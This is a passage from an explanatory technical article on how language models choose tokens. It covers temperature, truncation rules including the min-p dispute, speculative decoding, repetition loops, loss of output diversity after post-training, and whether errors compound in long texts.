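At T = 2, for example, the logits become 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which the softmax then converts into probabilities. Temperature changes the ratios between the probabilities but not their ranking. Each token here is e^(1/T) times as probable as the one below it, which is 7.4 times at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. A very high temperature would make all five almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and can miss a more probable sequence in the same way. It ends up at "the city" because temperature sharpens the distribution at each step separately.

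Default temperatures typically lie between 0.6 and 1. In July 2026, La Rosa found 0.6 in the settings file of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in the widely used program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the documentation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces.

### Cutting off the tail

*Truncation* rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens, however the probability is distributed. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced *nucleus sampling*, or *top-p*, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches p. It therefore keeps few tokens when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced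 min-p to the research literature and recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

With the temperature applied first, the rules keep these tokens:

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | toast, eggs | toast, eggs | toast, eggs |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | toast, eggs | toast, eggs, fruit | toast, eggs, fruit, soup |
| Min-p, 0.1 | toast, eggs | toast, eggs, fruit | all five |

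At T = 1, toast and eggs total 87%, so nucleus sampling with a 90% threshold also includes fruit. Min-p sets its cutoff at a tenth of the top token's 63.6%, or 6.4%, which keeps fruit but excludes soup. At T = 2, the cutoff drops to 4.3%, and even gravel is kept.

In this tiny vocabulary, min-p is more permissive than nucleus sampling at high temperature. It has the opposite reputation because real vocabularies have an enormous tail of unlikely tokens. If we add 100,000 nonsense tokens to the example, each with a logit of −10, they share 5% of the probability at T = 1, and nucleus sampling still keeps only toast, eggs and fruit. At T = 2 they share 97.5%, so plain sampling would almost always produce nonsense, even though each token is still very unlikely. Nucleus sampling has to keep about 90,000 of them to reach 90%. Min-p keeps none, because it compares each token only with toast. Real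 tails are not this flat, but the effect is in the same direction.

Nguyen and colleagues give a milder example from an actual model. The prompt describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that falls to 34.4%. Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture" to be sampled, while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

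The order of the two adjustments also affects which tokens can be chosen. If a program truncates before applying a temperature of 2, nucleus sampling uses the probabilities at T = 1 and removes soup, which it would have kept if the temperature had been applied first. Llama.cpp truncates first by default. La Rosa tried both orders at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points.

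### What truncation does to the learned distribution

At T = 1, nucleus sampling changes the probabilities slightly in a single step. It removes soup and gravel, which together hold 4.3% of the probability, and scales up the rest: toast rises from 63.6% to 66.5%, eggs from 23.4% to 24.5%, and fruit from 8.6% to 9.0%.

Truncation has a large effect over a long text. If every step resembled this one, a 100-token text drawn from the full distribution would avoid the tail at every step only about 1% of the time (0.957^100). Truncation makes the other 99% of texts impossible. Most human-written passages of that length would be impossible too, because people sometimes write unlikely words, as when they describe eating soup for breakfast. A truncated model would have infinite log loss on these passages, like an n-gram model without smoothing.

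The argument for truncating anyway is that the model's estimates are worst in the tail. The softmax always assigns gravel some probability, and training provides little evidence about how small it should be. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that cutting off tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in that position. As a simplified example, suppose no probability in the model is wrong by more than two percentage points. Soup, at 3.2%, must then have a true probability of at least 1.2%, while gravel, at 1.2%, might have a true probability of zero. A cutoff at 2% removes gravel and keeps soup.

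That guarantee doesn't cover possible tokens that fall below the cutoff, and a nucleus of 0.9 removes both soup and gravel. Finlayson and colleagues also developed a way to find possible tokens without a threshold. It uses a known weakness of language models called the *softmax bottleneck*. A model computes the logits of perhaps 100,000 tokens from a list of only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, so it can't produce every possible distribution, and its errors follow a pattern. On open-ended text at settings close to greedy, the method beat its threshold-based counterparts on both automatic measures and human ratings.

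Temperature changes the distribution without making any token impossible, but it undoes calibration. At T = 0.5, the program writes "toast" 86.5% of the time, although the model's estimate is 63.6%. Asking a question ten times and counting how often each answer appears measures the model's confidence only at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became the subject of an unusually public argument. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it produces both better and more varied text than other rules, and the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) chose their paper for an oral presentation, as it did for about 1% of submissions. Much of their benchmark evidence came from testing Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

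| Accuracy (%) | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 6.2 | 0 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and Mistral 7B never scored much above that at any temperature. Despite the large gaps between min-p and top-p at high temperature, min-p preserved little more at T = 3 than the model's ability to name an option, which top-p did not preserve. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, both rules did best at the lowest temperature, where top-p was slightly ahead.

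*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined all the evidence. In the human study, participants had rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. The original paper did not include a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. Its analysis also pooled every condition into one statistical test, including a condition with top-p set to 0.1. In the breakfast example, a nucleus of 0.1 contains only toast, so sampling from it is the same as greedy decoding. The three stories in that condition scored as low as 1.8 for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues left that condition out and ran twelve separate comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5% level, and in one after a correction for the chance that some of twelve tests succeed by luck.

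Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the tuning. Trying more settings and reporting the best result raises the score through noise alone, so a rule tested at more settings has an advantage. In the evaluation that used a language model as judge, min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own GSM8K tests on nine model families and sizes, each before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures and with the same number of settings for each rule. The tests took about 6,000 hours of processor time, and min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. After min-p's inventors pointed out that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models, a rerun gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models.

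Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which came from searching the code-sharing site GitHub for "min-p". They kept their main claims and ran a second human study with a different story, scoring guide and settings, which they say reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the second study's data that min-p led only in conditions where every rule scored worse than it did in other conditions.

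The argument has continued. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026), Schaeffer writes that conferences have repeatedly rejected the re-analysis, and makes the same complaint about p-less sampling, a newer rule that ICLR honoured in 2026. On one test, ordinary top-p with a better setting scored 0.264, while p-less scored 0.267. This is one side's account, but readers can check the point about tuning against the published numbers.

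La Rosa's experiment does the most to reconcile the two sides because it varied only the model and the decoding rule. It tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. As the temperature rose, six models lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. On six of those seven, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. The experiment also tested truncation at 1.3 on four of the models with the larger losses. Every rule improved their accuracy, and the best brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7.

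The way the fragile models collapsed fits the calculation about the tail of the distribution. At temperature 1.3, they ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, rather than giving more wrong answers. In a sample of Llama 3.1's replies that hit the limit at that temperature, every one was incoherent.

Min-p's advantage thus seems real, but mostly at temperatures that few people use. Research on new rules still focuses on high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which introduces a rule that keeps the same tokens whatever the temperature, reports results for temperatures up to 10. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, and no reasoning mode, and the results don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points at ordinary temperatures. The experiment also didn't include creative writing, for which min-p's inventors designed it. The evidence for that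 use is still the two contested human studies and the scores of automated judges.

### Guessing ahead and checking

The loop needs one full run of the model per token, and each run spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. *Speculative decoding*, which Google researchers and a DeepMind team developed independently in 2022 and 2023, gets several tokens out of one run. A small, fast *draft model* writes a few tokens ahead. The large *target model* can then process all of them in a single run because, as in teacher forcing, the tokens are already in place. That run takes about as long as a run for one token.

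The program then goes through the draft from left to right. Let P be the target model's probability for a token and D the draft model's. The program accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, P/D), so it always keeps the token if P is at least as large as D, and sometimes rejects it if P is smaller. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which P is greater than D, each with probability proportional to P − D.

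Here are the breakfast probabilities, rounded, with an invented draft model that is too fond of fruit:

| Token | P | D | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| eggs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| fruit | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| soup | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
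| gravel | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column always equals the first column of probabilities. The probability that a token is drafted and accepted is D × min(1, P/D), which is the smaller of P and D. In this example, the program rejects 17% of drafted tokens. The draft model's probabilities for toast and eggs are also too low by a total of 17 percentage points, so the replacements exactly make up the difference. A bad draft model slows generation but does not change the distribution of the output. The program can also use temperature and truncation by applying them to both sets of probabilities first.

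If each drafted token has the example's 83% chance of acceptance, a cycle with a four-token draft yields about 3.6 tokens on average, including the one the target model adds at the end. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the draft model took 1.8 milliseconds per token and Chinchilla took 14.1. A cycle would therefore last about 21 milliseconds, or 6 per token, which is 2.4 times as fast as the plain loop. They measured speed-ups of 1.9 to 2 times on news summaries and 2.5 times on computer code, where stock phrases are easy to guess. Quality scores barely changed, with 45.1% of programs correct without the draft model and 47.0% with it. Longer drafts eventually stop helping, because after one rejection all the later tokens in the draft are discarded.

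Google's Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Looking back at speculative decoding*, describe the technique as faster and cheaper with no loss of quality. That holds for the exact rule, but some systems simplify it. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a widely used shortcut, drawing the replacement from P itself, is only approximate. In the example, it would give toast 61% instead of 64% and fruit 10.5% instead of 9%, shifting the output towards the draft model's probabilities. Another common variant, which *DMTP* (2026) describes, draws a token from the target model at each position and accepts the drafted token if the two match. The output is always the target model's own draw, so its distribution is preserved, but the drafted token is accepted only 39% of the time here, instead of 83%.

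Newer systems mainly improve the drafting step. EAGLE-3 replaces the separate draft model with a small add-on to the target model, 2% to 5% of its size, and LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) reports decoding two to three times as fast. Most systems still draft one token at a time. Yu, Mu and colleagues (2026) remove that bottleneck by drafting a whole block of tokens at once, and report a threefold speed-up in *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs*.

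With exact checking, none of this changes how likely each text is to be generated. A chatbot that delivers five tokens at a time may still be sampling from the distribution of a model that chooses them one by one, and the extra speed does not remove any faults caused by choosing them that way.

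## Repetition, blandness and sameness in generated text

Greedy decoding and beam search would produce poor text for open-ended prompts even if the model's probabilities were perfect, because the most probable text differs from typical text.

### Why the most probable text is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody should expect to see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million (1.5⁴⁰) times less probable. But there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have an 8% chance of occurring. The chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is 97%.

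A perfect model of this coin gives heads a probability of 0.6 at every step. Greedy decoding then writes "heads" 100 times, while sampling produces sequences that resemble real tosses. A typical sequence has a perplexity of about 1.96 and the all-heads sequence 1.67, so a text can be too predictable to be natural.

Most words in human writing are fairly predictable, but occasionally one is not, so a long passage without any surprises is unlike nearly everything people write. *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a general pattern in which quality rises with probability up to a point near the entropy of human text, then falls.

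### Text degeneration in GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* measured this in 2019 on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. The model received the openings of web pages, up to 40 tokens long, and continued each for up to 200 tokens. The researchers generated 5,000 passages with each decoding rule, scored them by GPT-2's own perplexity, and counted those that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times.

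| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more predictable than human writing. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Measured repetition fell with wider beams, largely because they produced shorter passages.

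Plain sampling had the opposite fault, producing passages that had a higher average log loss than human text and often made no sense. Text sampled from a perfect model would have the same average log loss as human text, so this gap comes from errors in GPT-2's probabilities, whereas greedy decoding would fail even without those errors.

The paper conjectured that human text is unpredictable because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the coin example shows that the most likely sequence can be atypical even without such a motive.

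### How a loop tightens

In a language model, each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found this for the vast majority of phrases it tested, even random ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports a stronger effect for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding picks such sentences, so it tends to start loops that are hard to leave.

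The rising probability can be a sensible prediction. Real documents include song refrains, log files and spam. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a line endlessly, and in all the others a line that has just appeared recurs 30% of the time. The best possible predictions are then:

| Repeats so far | Chance that the document is an endless one | Chance of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
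| 5 | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.6% |

In a real document, ten repeats are good evidence of an eleventh. A language model continues repeats in its own output the same way, even though they may have come from a few unlucky draws.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate how likely a model is to escape a repetition loop. A ten-token loop lasts another 20 rounds only if the model chooses the next token in the loop 200 times in a row. If the probability of each such choice is 0.95, the loop lasts that long about once in 28,000 cases. At 0.99 it does so 13% of the time, and at 0.999, 82%.

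Truncation can make a repetition loop impossible to escape. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one in the nucleus, so the program has to choose it. Chen and Wang call this a *lock*. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the prompts of eleven post-trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Nucleus sampling left between 71% and 100% of the passages locked, depending on the model, and plain sampling left none. But a loop can continue to the length limit without a lock. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, the model Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists, compared with 59 with its default settings.

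Loops are much easier to prevent at the start. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 passages with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They changed the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of looping passages fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

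### Data, objective or network

Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. Some blame repetition in the training text. The best evidence for this is a 2023 experiment in which Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on batches of text sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output, and hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training reduced the repetition.

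A second explanation is that the training objective causes these problems. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* argues that log loss favours safe words over informative ones because it scores one word at a time. Li and colleagues replied that methods that change the objective work because they penalise repetition in the data.

Other researchers point to copying circuits in the trained network, including attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This account is compatible with the one about training data, since a network learns to copy by training on text that repeats itself.

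Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 pretrained models. Each model starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens for each prediction. Zúñiga ran this test from 96 starting pairs and recorded how often the model ended up repeating one token forever. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the starts ended this way, mostly on the same token.

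How often a model got stuck did not depend on its training text alone. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers trained on the same text, the Pile, but Pythia with 160 million parameters got stuck from 43% of the starts and GPT-Neo with 125 million from 5%. The gap between the two families persisted at larger sizes. Most models in both families tended toward the newline token, but only Pythia kept repeating it.

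The census cannot refute the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed the training text and observed the effect. The models also differed in their training schedules and in how they split text into tokens, and any of these differences might explain the gap. It is also unclear whether the test predicts loops in ordinary use. When Vera Zúñiga let the models see the last 16 tokens instead of two, the effect disappeared in four of six. The results fit a combined explanation in which the training data leads models to copy and the details of each network affect how easily it gets stuck in a loop.

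### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less common in chatbots as models grew and their post-training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, whose long reasoning often restates facts and revisits earlier steps. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

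With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Developers had trained both on the output of a larger reasoning model, a method called *distillation*. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

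They showed how such errors can cause loops by training small transformers on a maze. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which reaches the goal. At each point, the training examples move towards the goal 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. The network learned to return but could not learn which branch was right, so it should split the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable choice. Greedy decoding went back and forth and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20%.

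Sampling broke these loops but did not help the network learn the right branch. In a version whose examples sometimes included wrong branches, the network took an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. When 0.1% of the examples were endless loops, the probability of going back approached 1 the longer a loop continued, as in the calculation above.

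For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems meant to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately.

| Model | Digits | Statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
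| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Models of every kind got stuck repeating digits, but it was mostly open reasoning models that got stuck repeating statements. The repeated statements tended to follow several sentences opening with "But" or "Wait", when the model had no new approach to try but kept generating. The ideas began to repeat before the wording did. Loops were rare on ordinary contest problems, and only one of twelve commercial configurations looped on any AIME problem from 2025.

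Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. The settings differ, since Duan and colleagues' main results come from sampling, and their own data are mixed. Looping fell from 62% in the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 50% in the one with 32 billion, but stayed near 30% in the newer Qwen3 models at every size. Neither paper covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

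### Remedies and their side effects

Raising the temperature reduces loops, but it also makes mistakes more likely. Other remedies act on the training or on the logits.

*Unlikelihood training* adds a penalty to the log loss when the model gives a high probability to a token that has already appeared. Ordinary text frequently reuses words, so this penalty often worsens the model's perplexity on it. Lee and colleagues note that the method also does not indicate which token should come instead. Their alternative trains the model on pairs of continuations from the point where a loop began, one that looped and one that did not. It reduced loops with only a small rise in perplexity.

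Most programs that run models also offer penalties on repeated tokens. A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared, and a *frequency penalty* subtracts an amount that grows with each appearance. A *repetition penalty* divides the logit by a set factor if it is positive and multiplies it by that factor if negative. All three also penalize tokens that have to recur, such as "the" and the newline. A stricter rule forbids any sequence of a chosen length from occurring twice. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found that this rule lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by at least ten points on school mathematics problems, whose solutions legitimately reuse expressions.

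Their paper evaluates DRY, a method Philipp Weidmann invented in 2024 and popular programs for running open models have adopted. DRY penalises a token only if it would continue a repeat of earlier text. If "the cat sat on the mat" has already appeared and the text now ends with "the cat sat on the", the match is five words long. At the default settings, and with one token per word, DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75³ = 4.3 from the logit of "mat", making it about 73 times less likely relative to other words. For a ten-token match, it subtracts about 70. To protect formatting, matches cannot run across newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks.

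In tests on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, 12.4% of steps extended a copied run of four or more tokens. DRY reduced this share to 6.5%, and the repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%.

Chen and Wang found that DRY fails to stop some loops because of its rule for protecting formatting. JSON, a common format for structured data, is full of colons and quotation marks, which keep the matches short. If the longest stretch between such marks is six tokens, the penalty can't exceed 4.3, however often the record repeats. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, that is too weak to let the model choose a different token when the repeated one has a probability above 99.85%. Across eleven models, 61% of loops with six-token stretches continued despite DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with eight-token stretches. When the models wrote freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had stretches of seven tokens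 or fewer.

Their fix adds a penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs, regardless of formatting marks. In 1,800 structured outputs, the number that looped fell from 167 with DRY alone to 34, and the number that looped until the length limit fell from 150 to 0. But neither version distinguishes unwanted loops from requested ones. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the models complied over 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% with it.

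Test results conflict on whether DRY reduces accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss on school mathematics problems with Llama 3 70B, while Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on two sets of mathematics problems with smaller models. Replacing DRY's penalty with the new one restored the lost accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped until it reached the length limit. However, the models listed fewer new items when asked for lists.

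### Narrower answers after post-training

A reply can be free of loops and still be almost the same as what every other user gets. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this sameness through the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between the lists.

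| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference training | Checked answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Chat model | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Checked answers only | – | – | – | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the pretrained model's diversity. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The reasoning model lost most of its diversity at the first stage, where its examples came from two other models. The chat model lost less at that stage, where its examples came from more sources.

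This fits with log loss, which leads a model to match the frequencies in its training data. If two models wrote all the examples, training reproduces their narrow range. Training for reward pushes towards sameness in a different way, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose one good answer earns a reward of 0.9 and another 0.8. Giving the first 70% of the time and the second otherwise earns 0.87 on average, less than the 0.9 from always giving the first. The Olmo results suggest that this effect was small for training on checked answers alone, except on school mathematics, where that stage removed 37% of the chat model's original variety.

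Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the reduction in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the post-trained models' stories were much more alike.

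Word choice stayed as varied as before or became more varied, but the meanings converged. Turning off the model's reasoning did not restore the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found the same loss in stories beginning "Once upon a time", even when the prompts asked for brainstorming or for several different stories at once. In most comparisons, larger post-trained models were less varied than smaller ones.

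### The same answers from different models

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, 61% of model-request pairs were still above 0.8, so changing the decoding rule had only a limited effect.

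Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request are bound to be somewhat alike. The earlier paper had compared its results with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

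They also repeated the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Across 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics, so the example overstates the general pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Together with the results on stories, this suggests that users can recover some, but not all, of the lost variety by changing their prompts.

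*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that model answers were more alike than human ones in all 13 languages it tested, although it compared each model with only about three human writers. Answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.857, and answers from different models 0.750, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again. Much of that extra variety may be in the wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored different models' answers at 0.905 for similarity of meaning and 0.341 for word overlap, on a scale where 1 means they are as close as two answers from one model.

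*The One-Word Census* (2026) avoided the problem of scoring similarity by asking 105 models for single words. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. For a condiment, they nearly always answered "ketchup" or "mustard". Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Open models with published intermediate versions shifted most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example replies.

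## Whether errors compound as the text grows longer

Even in a text without loops, one mistake can lead to another. Teacher forcing trains a model only on true preceding text, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call the damage from this mismatch *exposure bias*.

A language model that writes one odd sentence may then have to continue a text unlike any it trained on. Self-driving cars can have the same problem. A program that learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The recordings contain few examples of driving there, so it steers worse and drifts further.

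### The argument that long texts must fail

In a 2023 thread, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that compounding errors doom autoregressive models. If each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, he reasoned, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Here e is a variable, not the number 2.718 used in the softmax.

| Length in tokens | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
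|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.005% |

If each token has the same independent chance e of introducing an error, the chance that the text is still correct halves every 69 tokens when e is 1%, and every 693 tokens, or a little over a page, when e is 0.1%. Training can make e smaller, but LeCun concluded that only a model that does not write token by token could avoid this decline.

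The multiplication is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

If the chance of an error at each token, e, falls as the text grows, the chance that the whole text is correct can stop falling before it reaches zero. Suppose e is 1% for the first 100 tokens, 0.5% for the next 100, and keeps halving every 100 tokens. The chance of a fully correct text then levels off at about 13%. Real models do predict better with more context, but probably not that much better.

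The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model knows the subject of nine texts out of ten and makes no errors in them, but gets 10% of the tokens wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate is 1%, yet 90% of its 1,000-token texts are error-free, compared with the 0.004% that the table gives for independent errors.

The assumption that no error can be undone is the hardest to defend. A model can write the wrong answer to a multiplication and then correct it. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that the probability of error rises and then falls when a model revises a wrong estimate while reasoning. LeCun could reply that a text with a repaired slip never left the set of correct answers. But then e is the rate of only those errors that the model never repairs, which could be far below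 the rate of ordinary slips and can't be found by counting slips.

The formula also gives the probability of a correct text for a system that chooses all n tokens at once, each with an independent chance e of being wrong. Writing in order adds only the restriction that earlier tokens cannot be changed. The case against autoregressive models therefore depends on how well they can correct a mistake in the text that follows it.

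### Adding a chance of recovery

Miranda's alternative has two states, on track and off track. At each token, a text that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If p is the share of time on track, then p × e = (1 − p) × r, which gives

p = r / (e + r)

If the chance of going off track at each token (e) is 1% and the chance of getting back on track (r) is 20%, the long-run share of tokens that are on track (p) is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. A text that starts on track gets close to this share within about 20 tokens and stays near it however long the text grows.

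This model is much more likely to be on track at the end of a text than to have stayed on track throughout. Over 1,000 tokens, it leaves the track between nine and ten times on average and takes about five tokens to return each time. Its chance of never leaving is 0.004%.

In a maths problem, only the final answer has to be right, so a reasoning model can make ten slips in its working and still give the right answer if it repairs them. In a biography, every statement has to be right, so a wrong date on the first page is still an error even if every later page is accurate, unless the model goes back and corrects it.

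Recovery also has to cover every kind of error to prevent an exponential decline. If one token in 10,000 starts a mistake that the model never repairs, the chance of avoiding all such mistakes over n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ, which halves every 6,931 tokens. That is 100 times the halving length at a 1% error rate, but the decline is still exponential. Miranda proposes testing which error model fits better by measuring success at different lengths in a system with a proof checker, but gives no results.

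### If only a few tokens matter

Most tokens are easy. After "the capital of", a model is unlikely to go wrong on grammar, but it can easily name the wrong country. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split a text of n tokens into k *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and n − k others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

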